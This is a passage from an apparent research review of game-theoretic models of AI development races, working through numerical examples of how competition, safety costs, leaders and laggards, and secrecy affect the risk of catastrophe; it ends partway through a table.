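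Developers can stop at the limit of what is safe if danger begins abruptly beyond it. Suppose that, in the running example, looseness up to 0.10 is safe and each extra hundredth adds a full percentage point of risk. If both developers choose 0.10, each has a payoff of 0.200. If one moves to 0.11, its chance of winning rises to 52.4 per cent, but it also creates a 1 per cent risk, and its payoff falls to 0.197. Both choosing 0.10 is an equilibrium with no risk. How far competitors go can depend on how abruptly the danger starts, which is hard to know for a new technology.

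The elasticity condition rules out gains only from small steps, but an equilibrium must also rule out gains from large ones, which matters in large contests. Polborn states a separate condition for this, comparing the common level with every higher one. The elasticity condition is enough for two players and a straight-line risk. With three players, π = 0.1 and α = 30, it gives a risk of 39.2 per cent, but any player could gain by loosening a further 4 per cent. At high decisiveness, a player may gain nothing from a small step but capture most of the prize with a slightly longer one.

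### Many equilibria, from cautious to reckless

In the running example, every shared level of looseness from 1/13 (about 0.077) up to the ceiling of 0.9 is an equilibrium. This is because the survival elasticity rises with looseness, so the condition holds at every level above 1/13 too. The level of 1/13 is the best of these equilibria. If both developers are at 0.5, each has a payoff of −0.40. Neither gains by loosening further, because that would add too much danger, or by tightening alone, because the other developer keeps the risk at 50 per cent.

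Maximal looseness is an equilibrium whatever the prize, the decisiveness or the shape of the risk, because a player that restricts its technology while its rival is at the ceiling becomes weaker without reducing the risk. In the model, the same two developers with the same preferences could therefore face a risk anywhere between 7.7 and 90 per cent. Predicting one of these outcomes requires some further reason to expect it.

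Polborn follows Hirshleifer, who thought that players in a weakest-link game would naturally settle on the best equilibrium because it is better for all of them. Brooks quotes a version of this argument from a 1998 textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer, which says that since players match each other in every equilibrium, they will plausibly match where everyone gains most. Brooks accepts that this could happen but sees no guarantee that players who decide independently will all choose the best equilibrium.

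*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) gives stronger reasons to doubt that players will settle on the best equilibrium. It points out that experiments have not supported the idea that people select an equilibrium because it is best for everyone. It also studies games in which a generous contributor can partly make up for a stingy one, each of which has a single equilibrium. As generous contributors become less able to compensate, the game approaches a weakest-link game, and its equilibrium approaches one of the weakest-link game's many equilibria, but typically not the best one. If real catastrophe risk depends mainly, but not entirely, on the player with the loosest safety restriction, the best equilibrium of the weakest-link game may be a poor guide to what players will do, even when they are perfectly rational.

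Laboratory evidence on unknown thresholds is also discouraging. In the experiment in *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024), subjects had to reach a threshold of contributions to a public good. Uncertainty about the threshold was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, because nobody could compensate for one subject's low contribution. *Threatening thresholds* (Diekert, 2017) describes an experiment by Bochet and colleagues in which participants failed to coordinate on a cautious equilibrium that was better for all. It adds that it is unclear whether the participants could talk to each other, which makes a large difference in similar experiments. The heads of a few AI companies can talk to each other, so these results may be too pessimistic about them.

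The payoffs in the running example suggest that a leap to the most reckless outcome is unlikely. If a developer can choose only between 0.077 and 0.9, it will pick 0.9 only if it is more than 98 per cent sure that its rival has picked 0.9 too, because causing such a danger alone would be disastrous and it loses little by restraint when the danger exists anyway.

Safety slips much more easily in small steps. Suppose each developer chooses between risk levels of 0.077 and 0.10. A developer that loosens alone loses 0.004, while one that stays careful against a looser rival loses 0.023. Loosening is therefore better once the chance that the rival is looser exceeds about 15 per cent. If each developer thinks its rival is equally likely to end up slightly looser or slightly tighter than itself, its own last step adds danger only half the time. Each then counts only half of the marginal catastrophe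 risk, and the risk level at which they stop nearly doubles, from 0.077 to 0.143, even though neither expects the worst of its rival.

### Why a decisive contest leaves only the ceiling

When decisiveness, α, is high enough, the most reckless equilibrium is the only one. The pressure to loosen restrictions rises in proportion to α, but the survival elasticity has an upper limit, because in Polborn's model even an unrestricted technology has some chance of being safe. Once the pressure exceeds that limit, at least one player wants to loosen further at any level below the ceiling.

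Polborn emphasises that this can happen even if every player values winning trivially little compared with avoiding the catastrophe. The mathematics is right, but the smaller the prize, the more sensitive the contest must be to differences in technology. With two players, a linear risk and a ceiling at 90 per cent, the elasticity never exceeds 9. If π = 0.1, the restrained equilibria disappear when α passes 378. In such a contest, a technology that is 1 per cent stronger wins almost 98 per cent of the time. If π = 0.001, α has to pass 36,000, at which point an advantage of 0.01 per cent is nearly always enough to win, and few real contests can be that sensitive.

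The risk is already large at levels of decisiveness far below the limiting case, in which even a small advantage guarantees a win. At α = 30, players with π = 0.1 accept a 41.7 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that level, a technology that is 1 per cent stronger wins only 57 per cent of the time, and one that is 10 per cent stronger wins 95 per cent of the time. A market in which most customers choose the slightly better product, or a war in which a modest technical lead is usually decisive, might come close to this level.

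### One threshold or several

In Polborn's model, catastrophe depends only on the maximum looseness among the players, because they all develop variants of the same technology and share one critical level. Two developers with a looseness of 0.077 are therefore exactly as dangerous as one. If two AI systems could fail for unrelated reasons, each would add its own risk.

Suppose each developer in the running example has a separate critical level, independent of the other's. A small step by either developer still changes its prospects in the same proportion, so both again choose 1/13. But something can now go wrong in two ways, which raises the total risk from 7.7 per cent to 14.8 per cent. The kink also disappears, because a developer can always reduce the danger by tightening its own limits, even if its rival's are looser. This leaves 1/13 as the only common level that is an equilibrium. A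 shared threshold therefore makes the best outcome safer, but it also allows catastrophic outcomes near the ceiling.

Real AI systems probably lie between these extremes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, note that developers build most systems from a few similar foundation models (large models that people adapt to many uses), so many products may share the same hidden fault. In their model, two firms with positively correlated risks decide whether to deploy at once or test first. Deploying early wins a larger market share, which is worth most when both technologies turn out to be safe. This happens more often if their risks are closely correlated, so greater similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely.

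Choi and colleagues also find an opposite danger, which cannot arise in Polborn's model. If one firm's deployment reveals whether the other's technology is safe, each may wait for the other to deploy first. This result depends on their assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty product, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to learn from it.

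### Moving in turn and responding

Simultaneous choice matters because a player that tightens its limits cannot influence its rivals. Polborn mentions in a footnote that if players moved in turn, only the best equilibrium would remain, as in Varian's weakest-link games. The same holds in the running example, where the second developer matches any level from 0.077 upwards. The first therefore has no reason to go above 0.077, and if it chose a lower level, the second would overtake it.

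The claim does not hold when the best equilibrium is worse for the players than losing safely. At π = 0.1 and α = 30, a first mover that chooses about 0.41, as in the simultaneous game, can expect a payoff of −0.39. If it instead restricts its technology almost completely, to 0.001, its rival chooses about 0.0013, because that is enough to make victory nearly certain and more danger would gain it nothing. The first mover gives up the prize, but the risk falls from 41.7 to about 0.1 per cent and its payoff rises to almost zero. This works only if the first mover cannot loosen its limits later and the rival knows it.

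In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other at any time. The risk again comes from the most advanced technology, but it depends on how far that technology is ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which firms that are level with each other stay at the limit of what safety research has made safe, and a firm that gets ahead may pause. Only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high.

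Unlike in Polborn's model, the most reckless outcome is therefore not always an equilibrium. A firm that pauses can benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster, much like the first mover that gives up the prize. When both firms choose once, at the same time, the rival cannot react. Faster safety research also favours pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard rises linearly, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology can.

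Over time, players can also learn where the threshold is. In Diekert's model, several users share a resource, such as a freshwater reservoir that salt water will spoil if the water drops too low. If they increase their use and nothing happens, they know that the new level of use will remain safe. They have no reason to approach the threshold in several small steps, so they do any experimenting at the start and can then stay at the level of use they have reached. As in Polborn's model, cautious equilibria can exist alongside one in which the users exhaust the resource immediately.

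The running example behaves the same way. If both developers survive at 0.077 and repeat the contest, they know that this level is safe, but the next step is as hazardous as before. Neither gains by going further, so the second contest carries no risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a technology remains dangerous for as long as it is ahead of safety research, even if both firms have stopped developing it. A period without disaster proves safety if the danger lies in crossing a fixed line, but not if it comes from continuing to operate a system that nobody yet knows how to control.

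## Safety and capability as direct costs

In Polborn's main model, developers pay nothing to loosen or tighten their limits. Real developers spend money on chips, electricity and researchers to make systems more capable, and on testing and monitoring to make them safer. These two kinds of expense have opposite effects on a race, so any claim about "costly safety" depends on which kind it refers to.

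In the running example, where two developers value winning at π = 0.4, the best equilibrium has a risk of 7.7 per cent if looseness is free. If each unit of looseness costs a developer 0.5, because it comes from investment in capability, the risk falls to 5.6 per cent. If a developer instead pays 0.5 for each unit of looseness it gives up, because safety work costs money, the risk rises to 12.5 per cent.

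### A price on going further

Polborn briefly describes, only in words, a version of his model in which looseness, x, is a costly investment in the dangerous technology. If each unit costs c, a player's payoff is the main model's payoff minus c·x. Polborn does not report the figures below, which are derived from his description.

A developer below the frontier now has a direct cost of c for each extra unit. A frontier player has the same cost plus the marginal catastrophe loss. In the example, c is 0.5 and the catastrophe loss is 1.2 per unit, which is the sum of the harm from a catastrophe (1) and the value of an even chance of the prize (0.2). Each extra unit therefore costs a frontier player 1.7.

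The offsetting benefit is a better chance of winning. When both developers have the same looseness x, this benefit is 0.1(1 − x)/x per unit, which shrinks as x rises.

| Shared looseness | Benefit per extra unit | What each developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 2.40 | Goes further, because the benefit exceeds 1.7 |
| 0.056 | 1.70 | Stays (the best equilibrium) |
| 0.100 | 0.90 | Stays |
| 0.167 | 0.50 | Stays (the loosest equilibrium) |
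| 0.300 | 0.23 | Cuts back, because the benefit is below 0.5 |

The price on looseness makes the best equilibrium only a little safer, but it removes most of the reckless ones. When looseness was free, equilibria existed up to the ceiling of 90 per cent. Now a developer with a reckless rival can save money by holding back. At the ceiling, each developer has a 10 per cent chance of survival and then an even chance of winning, so the prize is worth 0.02 to it, while matching its rival costs 0.45. For these developers, any price above about 0.022 per unit of looseness rules out an equilibrium at the ceiling, however decisive the contest.

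Despite the lower risk, the developers are slightly worse off. At the best equilibrium, each has an expected payoff of 0.106, compared with 0.108 when looseness is free, because the expense outweighs the benefit of the added safety.

### Which of Polborn's results survive

Polborn expects a direct cost to leave his main results "qualitatively unaffected", with one exception that concerns decisive contests. The running example supports this expectation on some points but not on others.

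His first result is that all players choose the same looseness. He acknowledges that a player who cares much less about winning may now stay behind. In the example, a rival matches a leader at 0.056 if the rival's π is above about 0.12, less than a third of the leader's. Developers can therefore differ a good deal and still end up level.

Polborn also finds that only the most eager player's valuation matters. This still holds for the best equilibrium, as long as the rival keeps up with the leader. A rival with π = 0.05 does not, which reduces the pressure on the leader. The rival settles at a looseness of 0.020 and the leader at 0.046, so the risk is 4.6 per cent instead of 5.6. The less eager player also limits how bad a shared equilibrium can get, because it is the first to cut back. If its π is 0.2, the risk in the loosest equilibrium falls from 16.7 to 9.1 per cent.

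The exception that Polborn concedes is large, because the costless model's most alarming prediction holds only if looseness is almost free. In that model, the ceiling is the only equilibrium when the contest is decisive enough. With a price of 0.5, no shared level is an equilibrium once decisiveness, α, exceeds 6.8, because each developer would rather spend nothing than pay for an even chance of the prize. The developers must then choose their levels at random. In the limiting case, where the stronger technology always wins, these levels lie between zero and 0.317, and the risk averages about 25 per cent instead of 90.

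Safer technology that halves the danger of each unit of looseness leaves the risk unchanged when looseness has no price. With the price, developers respond by loosening by only 57 per cent, and the risk falls from 5.6 to 4.3 per cent. Adding a third identical developer lowers the risk slightly in both versions, from 7.7 to 7.3 per cent without the price and from 5.6 to 5.2 per cent with it.

### A price on being safe

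If safety costs money, a frontier player saves 0.5 for each unit by which it loosens its limits. Its net cost of going further falls from 1.2 to 0.7, so the risk rises to 12.5 per cent. The ceiling also remains an equilibrium, because a developer that tightens its limits alone now spends money and becomes weaker. If safety costs more than about 1.19 per unit, the ceiling is the only equilibrium.

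The Anh Han and several co-authors have built a series of models in which safety is expensive and slows teams down. The first appears in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), where two teams race over many rounds to dominate a field of AI. In each round, a safe team pays a cost c and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and advances at a higher speed, v. The teams share a market benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish takes a prize, B. A team that is unsafe throughout loses everything with probability r, and one that is unsafe half the time does so with probability r/2.

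With c = 1, b = 4 and v = 1.5, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. If only one is safe, it earns 0.6 and its rival earns 2.4.

Han and colleagues do not assume that teams work out the best reply to their rivals. They use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population by imitation. Each of 100 virtual teams has a fixed strategy. It is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means that it starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move. From time to time a team compares its average payoff with another's and may adopt the other's strategy, with probability

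1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference)),

where β is the strength of imitation. At β = 0.1, a team copies one that earns 10 more with a probability of 73 per cent, and one that earns 10 less with a probability of 27 per cent. Occasional random changes keep every strategy available. The calculation gives the share of time that the population spends with each strategy. In a large population, the strategy that spreads more easily is the one that earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to use either.

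### Short races and long races

In a short race, the prize far outweighs everything else. If B is 10,000 and safe teams need 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round. The formulas give these payoffs per round when v = 1.5 and nobody detects unsafe conduct. A safe team that meets an unsafe one gets 0.6 in every row.

| Risk of losing everything (r) | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | What spreads |
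|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 122 | 62 | Unsafe conduct |
| 60% | 51 | 61 | 31 | Unsafe conduct |
| 75% | 51 | 38 | 19 | Unsafe conduct |
| 90% | 51 | 15 | 8 | Safe conduct |

At a 20 per cent risk, unsafe conduct spreads and earns the teams more than safe conduct would. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone, which extends up to r = 1 − 1/v, or 33 per cent. The dilemma zone runs from there to r = 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 per cent. In this zone, unsafe conduct spreads although all the teams would earn more if they were safe. Above 78 per cent, safe conduct spreads without help. The dilemma zone grows with the number of teams, and with five it extends to 94 per cent.

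The dilemma zone contains two different problems, separated at r = 1 − 1/(2v), or 67 per cent. Below that level, a team gains by being unsafe even against a safe rival. At 60 per cent, for example, it earns 61 by being unsafe and 51 by being safe. Above that level, a team would lose by being unsafe against a safe rival, so two safe teams are in equilibrium, and teams that could trust each other would need no further incentive to be safe. Unsafe conduct still spreads at 75 per cent, because a safe team earns almost nothing if its rival is unsafe.

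The cost of safety, c, appears in none of these thresholds because it is negligible compared with the prize. In a short race, the cost of safety is therefore effectively just lost speed.

In a long race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and the cost of safety matters more than speed. If nobody detects unsafe conduct, conditionally safe teams have the advantage over unsafe ones when the risk r is above c/b, which is 25 per cent in the example. Two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones when r is below 2c/b, or 50 per cent. Between these thresholds the dilemma is reversed, since safe conduct tends to prevail although the teams would earn more by taking risks. Halving the cost of safety halves both thresholds, so safe conduct spreads at lower levels of risk. Conditional safety succeeds here because teams have many rounds to retaliate, whereas in a short race a one-round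 lead is enough to win the prize.

Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff, which excludes harm to anyone else, so the claim that unsafe conduct can be better for society needs care. They also average payoffs per round, so a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time counts for one and a half times as much. If the short race used total payoffs instead, two unsafe teams would do better than two safe ones only at risks below 0.7 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the original. The innovation zone in a short race therefore depends almost entirely on the value of getting the technology sooner.

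In the basic model, a setback harms only the unsafe team. Han and colleagues also analyse a variant in which a disaster destroys the safe rival's payoff too. The thresholds for a short race do not change, but in a long race conditional safety needs a risk above 50 per cent, rather than 25, to have the advantage, because it no longer protects a team from its rival's disaster. In Polborn's model, players below the frontier match a reckless rival for the same reason.

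Imitation is a questionable assumption for catastrophes, because it requires teams to go through many races and see which conduct paid off.

### Punishments, rewards and promises

Han and colleagues conclude that regulating a short race helps only in the dilemma zone. At lower risks, regulation would suppress conduct that benefits the teams, and at higher risks it is unnecessary. In the dilemma zone of a long race, they recommend encouraging risk-taking, for example by monitoring less. A regulator would have to know both the level of risk and the length of the race, and these are hardest to know when a technology is new.

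Teams can also punish each other for being unsafe. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a short race in which a safe team can slow down an unsafe one by also slowing itself. This can work even if both teams slow equally. If both come to a halt, nobody wins the prize by being unsafe, and punishing teams have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone. But punishment that slows the unsafe team a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses unsafe conduct in the innovation zone, which the paper calls over-regulation.

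Rewards, where one safe team speeds up another, avoid this problem but are usually weaker. A safe team does best by accepting rewards without giving any, so teams that give them remain rare. The paper favours rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is known to be high.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues propose letting teams choose whether to promise each other to be safe, and punishing only those that break the promise. A team that refuses may take risks freely, but rivals that were willing to promise will then be unsafe too, so refusing doesn't let it win easily. At low risk, most teams refuse and take risks. Over much of the dilemma zone, teams that keep their promises and punish cheats become dominant. The regulator no longer has to estimate the risk, but some cheats survive if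 punishment is weak.

The scheme is less convincing for a shared catastrophe. It deters a team from refusing to promise by threatening that its careful rival will become careless. Carrying out this threat endangers only the rival if the setback is personal, but it makes everyone less safe if the danger is shared and each team adds its own risk.

More recent models add people outside the race and the cost of checking on developers. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), developers pay extra to comply with safety rules, and users can base their trust on the regulator's reputation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators, and its regulators must pay for effective audits. *Trust or Check?* (2026) lets users monitor AI systems themselves and identifies the cost of monitoring as a key influence on whether developers build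 safely. If monitoring is too expensive, companies can shift growing risks onto their users. These models partly address the criticism in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) that existing work concentrates on winner-takes-all races and neglects the social context of AI development.

### People and language models in the same race

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han used the payoffs per round from the example above (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2) and set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With strong imitation, their evolutionary model predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at these three levels. But the human participants made unsafe choices about equally often at 60 and 90 per cent. The model fits their choices best with weak imitation and frequent random changes of strategy. It can then reproduce the broad pattern, but it no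 longer has a sharp threshold.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game. The share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 56 per cent for human players. In exploratory races with three to five players, the effect of group size and position varied by model.

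These choices are poor evidence about the incentives in a race, because a player's choices can test a theory of how players weigh risks only if the player can calculate what a risk is worth. In a separate check, Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed when the same game was presented with a different story.

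### When the direction is uncertain

Some expenses can serve either safety or capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A higher price for computing power makes both more expensive, and the effect depends on how safety responds when a developer increases or decreases both uses together.

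In the model, performance is proportional to the computing power devoted to it, raised to the power g. The odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to the computing power devoted to safety, raised to the power h, and inversely proportional to performance raised to the power t. Multiplying both amounts of computing power by k therefore multiplies the odds by k^(h − tg). With g = h = 0.5, doubling both amounts raises the odds by 19 per cent if t = 0.5 and lowers them by 16 per cent if t = 1.5.

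Expensive computing power therefore makes a race between identical developers safer only if tg is greater than h, that is, if extra performance creates danger faster than extra safety work removes it. Jensen and colleagues found this by computing equilibria for many sets of values, not by a general proof. They also find that making computing power cheaper for just one developer can increase the danger at first, but a large enough subsidy reduces it, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful.

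Competition need not be dangerous even when safety is a direct expense. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build services on one provider's language model, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the agency pays for the mistake. Spending on safety therefore lowers a firm's costs from mistakes and helps it take business from its rivals. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, although the provider may spend too little because it does not receive the full benefit.

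Tsoy's result depends on limiting the model to ordinary accidents and excluding catastrophic risks. A firm gains an advantage from preventing accidents if its careless rivals bear the damage from theirs. A catastrophe harms careful and careless firms alike, so preventing one gives no such advantage.

Safety has no separate cost in the budget-share model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports as its main finding that a fixed pool of industry resources shifts towards speed when the industry is more fragmented. The table compares this model with the other representations.

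| Representation | What safety costs | Who pays | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost speed (Armstrong and colleagues) | Speed | The careful team | Raises it, because a team can win by cutting safety |
| Free restriction (Polborn's main model) | Strength, but no money | The restricted developer | Raises it, to 7.7% in the running example against zero for a lone developer |
| Price on the dangerous activity (Polborn's costly version) | Strength, but it saves money | The developer that goes further | Lowers it from 7.7% to 5.6% |
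| Price on safety (the running example reversed) | Strength and money | The careful developer | Raises it from 7.7% to 12.5% |
| Price on safety and lost speed (Han and colleagues) | Speed and money | The safe team | Raises it, through speed in short races and money in long ones |
| One input for both purposes (Jensen and colleagues) | Computing power | Every developer | A higher price lowers it only if danger grows faster than safety |
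| Prevention of a firm's own accidents (Tsoy) | Money | The firm that benefits, and its provider | Competition between the firms lowers the risk of ordinary accidents |
| Budget share (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | The speed that the same resources would buy | The developer that diverts them | Raises it as the industry fragments and resources move to speed |

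## Leaders and followers: who bears the added risk

In static models with a shared threshold, such as Polborn's, only a player at the frontier adds to the risk by going further, because everyone behind it is already exposed to the danger it has created. In dynamic models, where players can wait for each other, catch up or overtake, a leader also has to consider how its rival will respond, and a follower may take a gamble that a leader would refuse.

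### Pacing while a rival catches up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research sets a capability threshold that advances at a speed g, between 0 and 1. The hazard is zero up to this threshold and may rise with the leader's distance above it. The static rule therefore holds at every moment, since a follower adds no danger while it is behind, even at full speed.

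A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at a rate of e^(pA − qB). The firm's profit rises at rate p with its own capability and falls at rate q with its rival's. Because p is larger than q, both firms gain if they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh call these rates α and β, but this report uses p and q because α already stands for decisiveness.

In an invented example, a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 8 per cent and lowers its rival's by 4 per cent (p = 0.08 and q = 0.04). Safety research moves at half speed (g = 0.5), firms discount future profit at 10 per cent a year, and the hazard is a constant h whenever the leader is above the threshold. Two firms that start level at the threshold can pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety research. Their profits then grow by 2 per cent a year without risk. If both race, profits grow by 4 per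 cent a year until a disaster. Measured in years of current profit, the two courses are worth

pacing = 1 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5

racing = 1 / (0.10 − 0.04 + h).

Pacing is worth more than racing if h is above 2 per cent, or in general above (1 − g)(p − q). If the hazard rises with distance, the same comparison works with the effective hazard in place of h. The effective hazard is the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

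| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 3% | 12.5 | 11.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.1 | Only pacing |

Pacing becomes an equilibrium once the hazard reaches 2 per cent, but racing remains one until the hazard passes (1 − g)p, or 4 per cent. Between these levels, both firms would prefer to pace but may still race, so comparing payoffs does not show which equilibrium they will reach.

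The two cutoffs differ because a leader loses more profit growth by slowing alone than by slowing together with its rival. If both firms slow to the speed of safety research, each gives up 2 percentage points of profit growth. A leader that slows alone gives up 4 points, because its own progress halves while its rival's progress continues to erode the leader's profit at the full rate. For the leader, that loss is worth accepting to avoid a 5 per cent hazard but not a 3 per cent one.

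A higher hazard favours restraint in the pacing game, but in Tan's model it widens the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect deployment to leave them worse off. Unlike Tan's players, a leader in the pacing game can slow down expecting its rival to slow too once it has caught up.

### How long a leader will wait

In the pacing equilibrium, when one firm is ahead, the follower races until it catches up. The leader decides how far above the safety threshold to go, then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up. A leader exactly at the threshold can instead keep advancing at the speed of safety research. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also describes a leader that pauses while the follower races.

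A fast follower makes pausing more attractive to the leader, because the leader has less time to wait before both can pace. If the follower slowed down too, the leader would have less reason to wait.

A large lead can therefore make restraint less likely. In the example with a 3 per cent hazard, a leader at the threshold will let its rival catch up if its lead is less than about four years of full-speed work, a gap the rival needs up to eight years to close. With a longer lead, the leader does better by racing forever. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, a leader with a wide margin takes more care. The results differ because the leader in the pacing game loses profit throughout the wait, while in the 2013 model the race ends with one choice and a margin has no value beyond victory.

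Firms may also be too far above the threshold to turn back. Suppose they are level and the hazard is 3 per cent. Both will pause if safety research needs less than about 2.6 years to catch up with them. If it needs longer, both race on, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. At a hazard of 5 per cent, they would wait up to 5.9 years. An agreement to pace that is in both firms' interest today may no longer be so after a few more years of racing.

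These results assume that firms respond only to their current positions. If they can also respond to past conduct, they may do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this can work when a firm's own progress raises its profit faster than discounting and the hazard together reduce its value. In the example, progress would have to add more than 13 per cent a year to profit at a hazard of 3 per cent, instead of 8.

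### Progress that a rival cannot see

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models until they deploy them. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of the game with hidden models, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g) for each year of delay, and its rival cannot undo that lead by racing in response.

At a hazard of 3 per cent, the firms in the example can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 8.2 years. At 2.2 per cent, the longest delay is about 1.3 years. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when pacing is only slightly better than racing. No delay prevents pacing if the hazard is high enough that a firm would slow down even against a racing rival. If firms do better by racing than by pacing, even full openness cannot sustain pacing.

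Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator follow their research. They probably understate the value of doing so, because they assume that a model creates danger only after deployment. If an internal model can also cause a disaster, a firm that races in secret exposes its rival to danger before the rival can respond.

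### The firm that stops first

Firms in the pacing game can pause temporarily, but in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears as soon as both firms have stopped. Until then, the danger again depends only on the more advanced technology.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which a firm left to develop alone would choose to stop, so each knows that if it stops there, its rival will too. If a firm stops earlier, its rival may carry on, which is why early restraint is hard to achieve.

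In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a market that grows with their technology, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially. If they always split the market equally, they stop when the cumulative probability of disaster is 22 per cent. If better technology also wins a larger share, and this effect is as strong as the example assumes, there is an equilibrium in which both firms develop their technology to the ceiling, where the probability is 78 per cent. Each firm judges the danger correctly and continues because the larger share it could win is worth the added risk, but neither ends up with a larger share.

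The firm that stops first is worse off when its rival is slow to notice. During the delay, its own technology stays the same while its rival's improves, and both firms remain exposed to the danger the rival creates. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain.

When a firm also suspects that its rival would never stop, faster news can reduce the loss from waiting for proof of the rival's restraint so much that neither firm wants to stop first. This problem disappears if news arrives faster still, because a firm that stops can then expect its rival to respond almost at once. With very little trust, however, every equilibrium is an endless race.

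### When a laggard gives up and when it gambles

In these games, a follower never adds danger before it catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), drops that assumption. It models two states that compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which may rise by one at the end of each period. In every period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows.

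At level 3, the technology is safe and a state that leads can win with certainty. Below level 3, the strongest version a state can build is also the one it understands least. A state at level 2 can choose a weaker version that it understands better, but a state at level 1 can build only the weakest version. Both states lose 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, a state loses nothing if it wins and loses e, its enmity, if its rival wins.

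Suppose that an attempt by a laggard at level 1 has a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of disaster, and otherwise changes nothing. A laggard that would almost certainly lose anyway compares two quantities:

gain from a possible victory = 0.03 × e

loss from a possible disaster = 0.11 × (1 − e).

When e, which measures how much the laggard hates losing, is 0.5, its expected gain from the gamble is 0.015 and its expected loss is 0.055, so it waits. At e = 0.9 the gain is 0.027 and the loss is 0.011, so it takes the gamble, although it is far more likely to cause a disaster than to win. If its chance of winning were only 1 per cent, it would wait even at e = 0.9. A laggard is therefore most dangerous when it hates losing and is close enough to the leader to have some chance of winning.

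Catching up makes such a state safer. At level 2 it can deploy the same version with a 1 per cent risk of disaster and a 13 per cent chance of victory. The table gives the total probability that the race ends in disaster, calculated from these chances, a 1 per cent chance per period that a state gains a level of knowledge, and the other values from Stafford and colleagues' own comparison. Where there are several equilibria, the table uses the one with the lowest risk.

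| Enmity (e) | Leader at level 2, laggard at level 1 | Both at level 2 | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% | Waits |
| 0.15 | 3.4% | 6.8% | Waits |
| 0.50 | 6.7% | 6.8% | Waits |
| 0.90 | 40.7% | 6.8% | Gambles |

At low enmity, both states wait until the technology is safe. At slightly higher enmity, a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one, because the leader in an unequal race has enough of an advantage to wait, which equal states lack. At high enmity, the unequal race is six times as dangerous as the close one. Whether it would be safer for the laggard to catch up depends on whether it is currently waiting for the technology to be safe or going ahead before it is.

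The laggard's risk-taking can also make the leader less careful. A leader that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous technology may deploy its own strongest version sooner, hoping to win before the rival causes a disaster. This motive disappears if an accident harms only the state that causes it, but Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold in that case.

### How safer technology can invite riskier deployment

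Safety research reduces the danger of each version of a technology, but it can also lead states to deploy a version they otherwise would not. Economists call this risk compensation. In Polborn's model it can exactly cancel the benefit of safer technology, and in the model by Stafford and colleagues it can increase the risk.

In the example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. Deploying a version one level below the strongest a state can build always carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. Safety research lowers only the risk from the strongest version. Solving the model with the example's values gives these results.

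| Risk from the strongest version | What the states do | Probability that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
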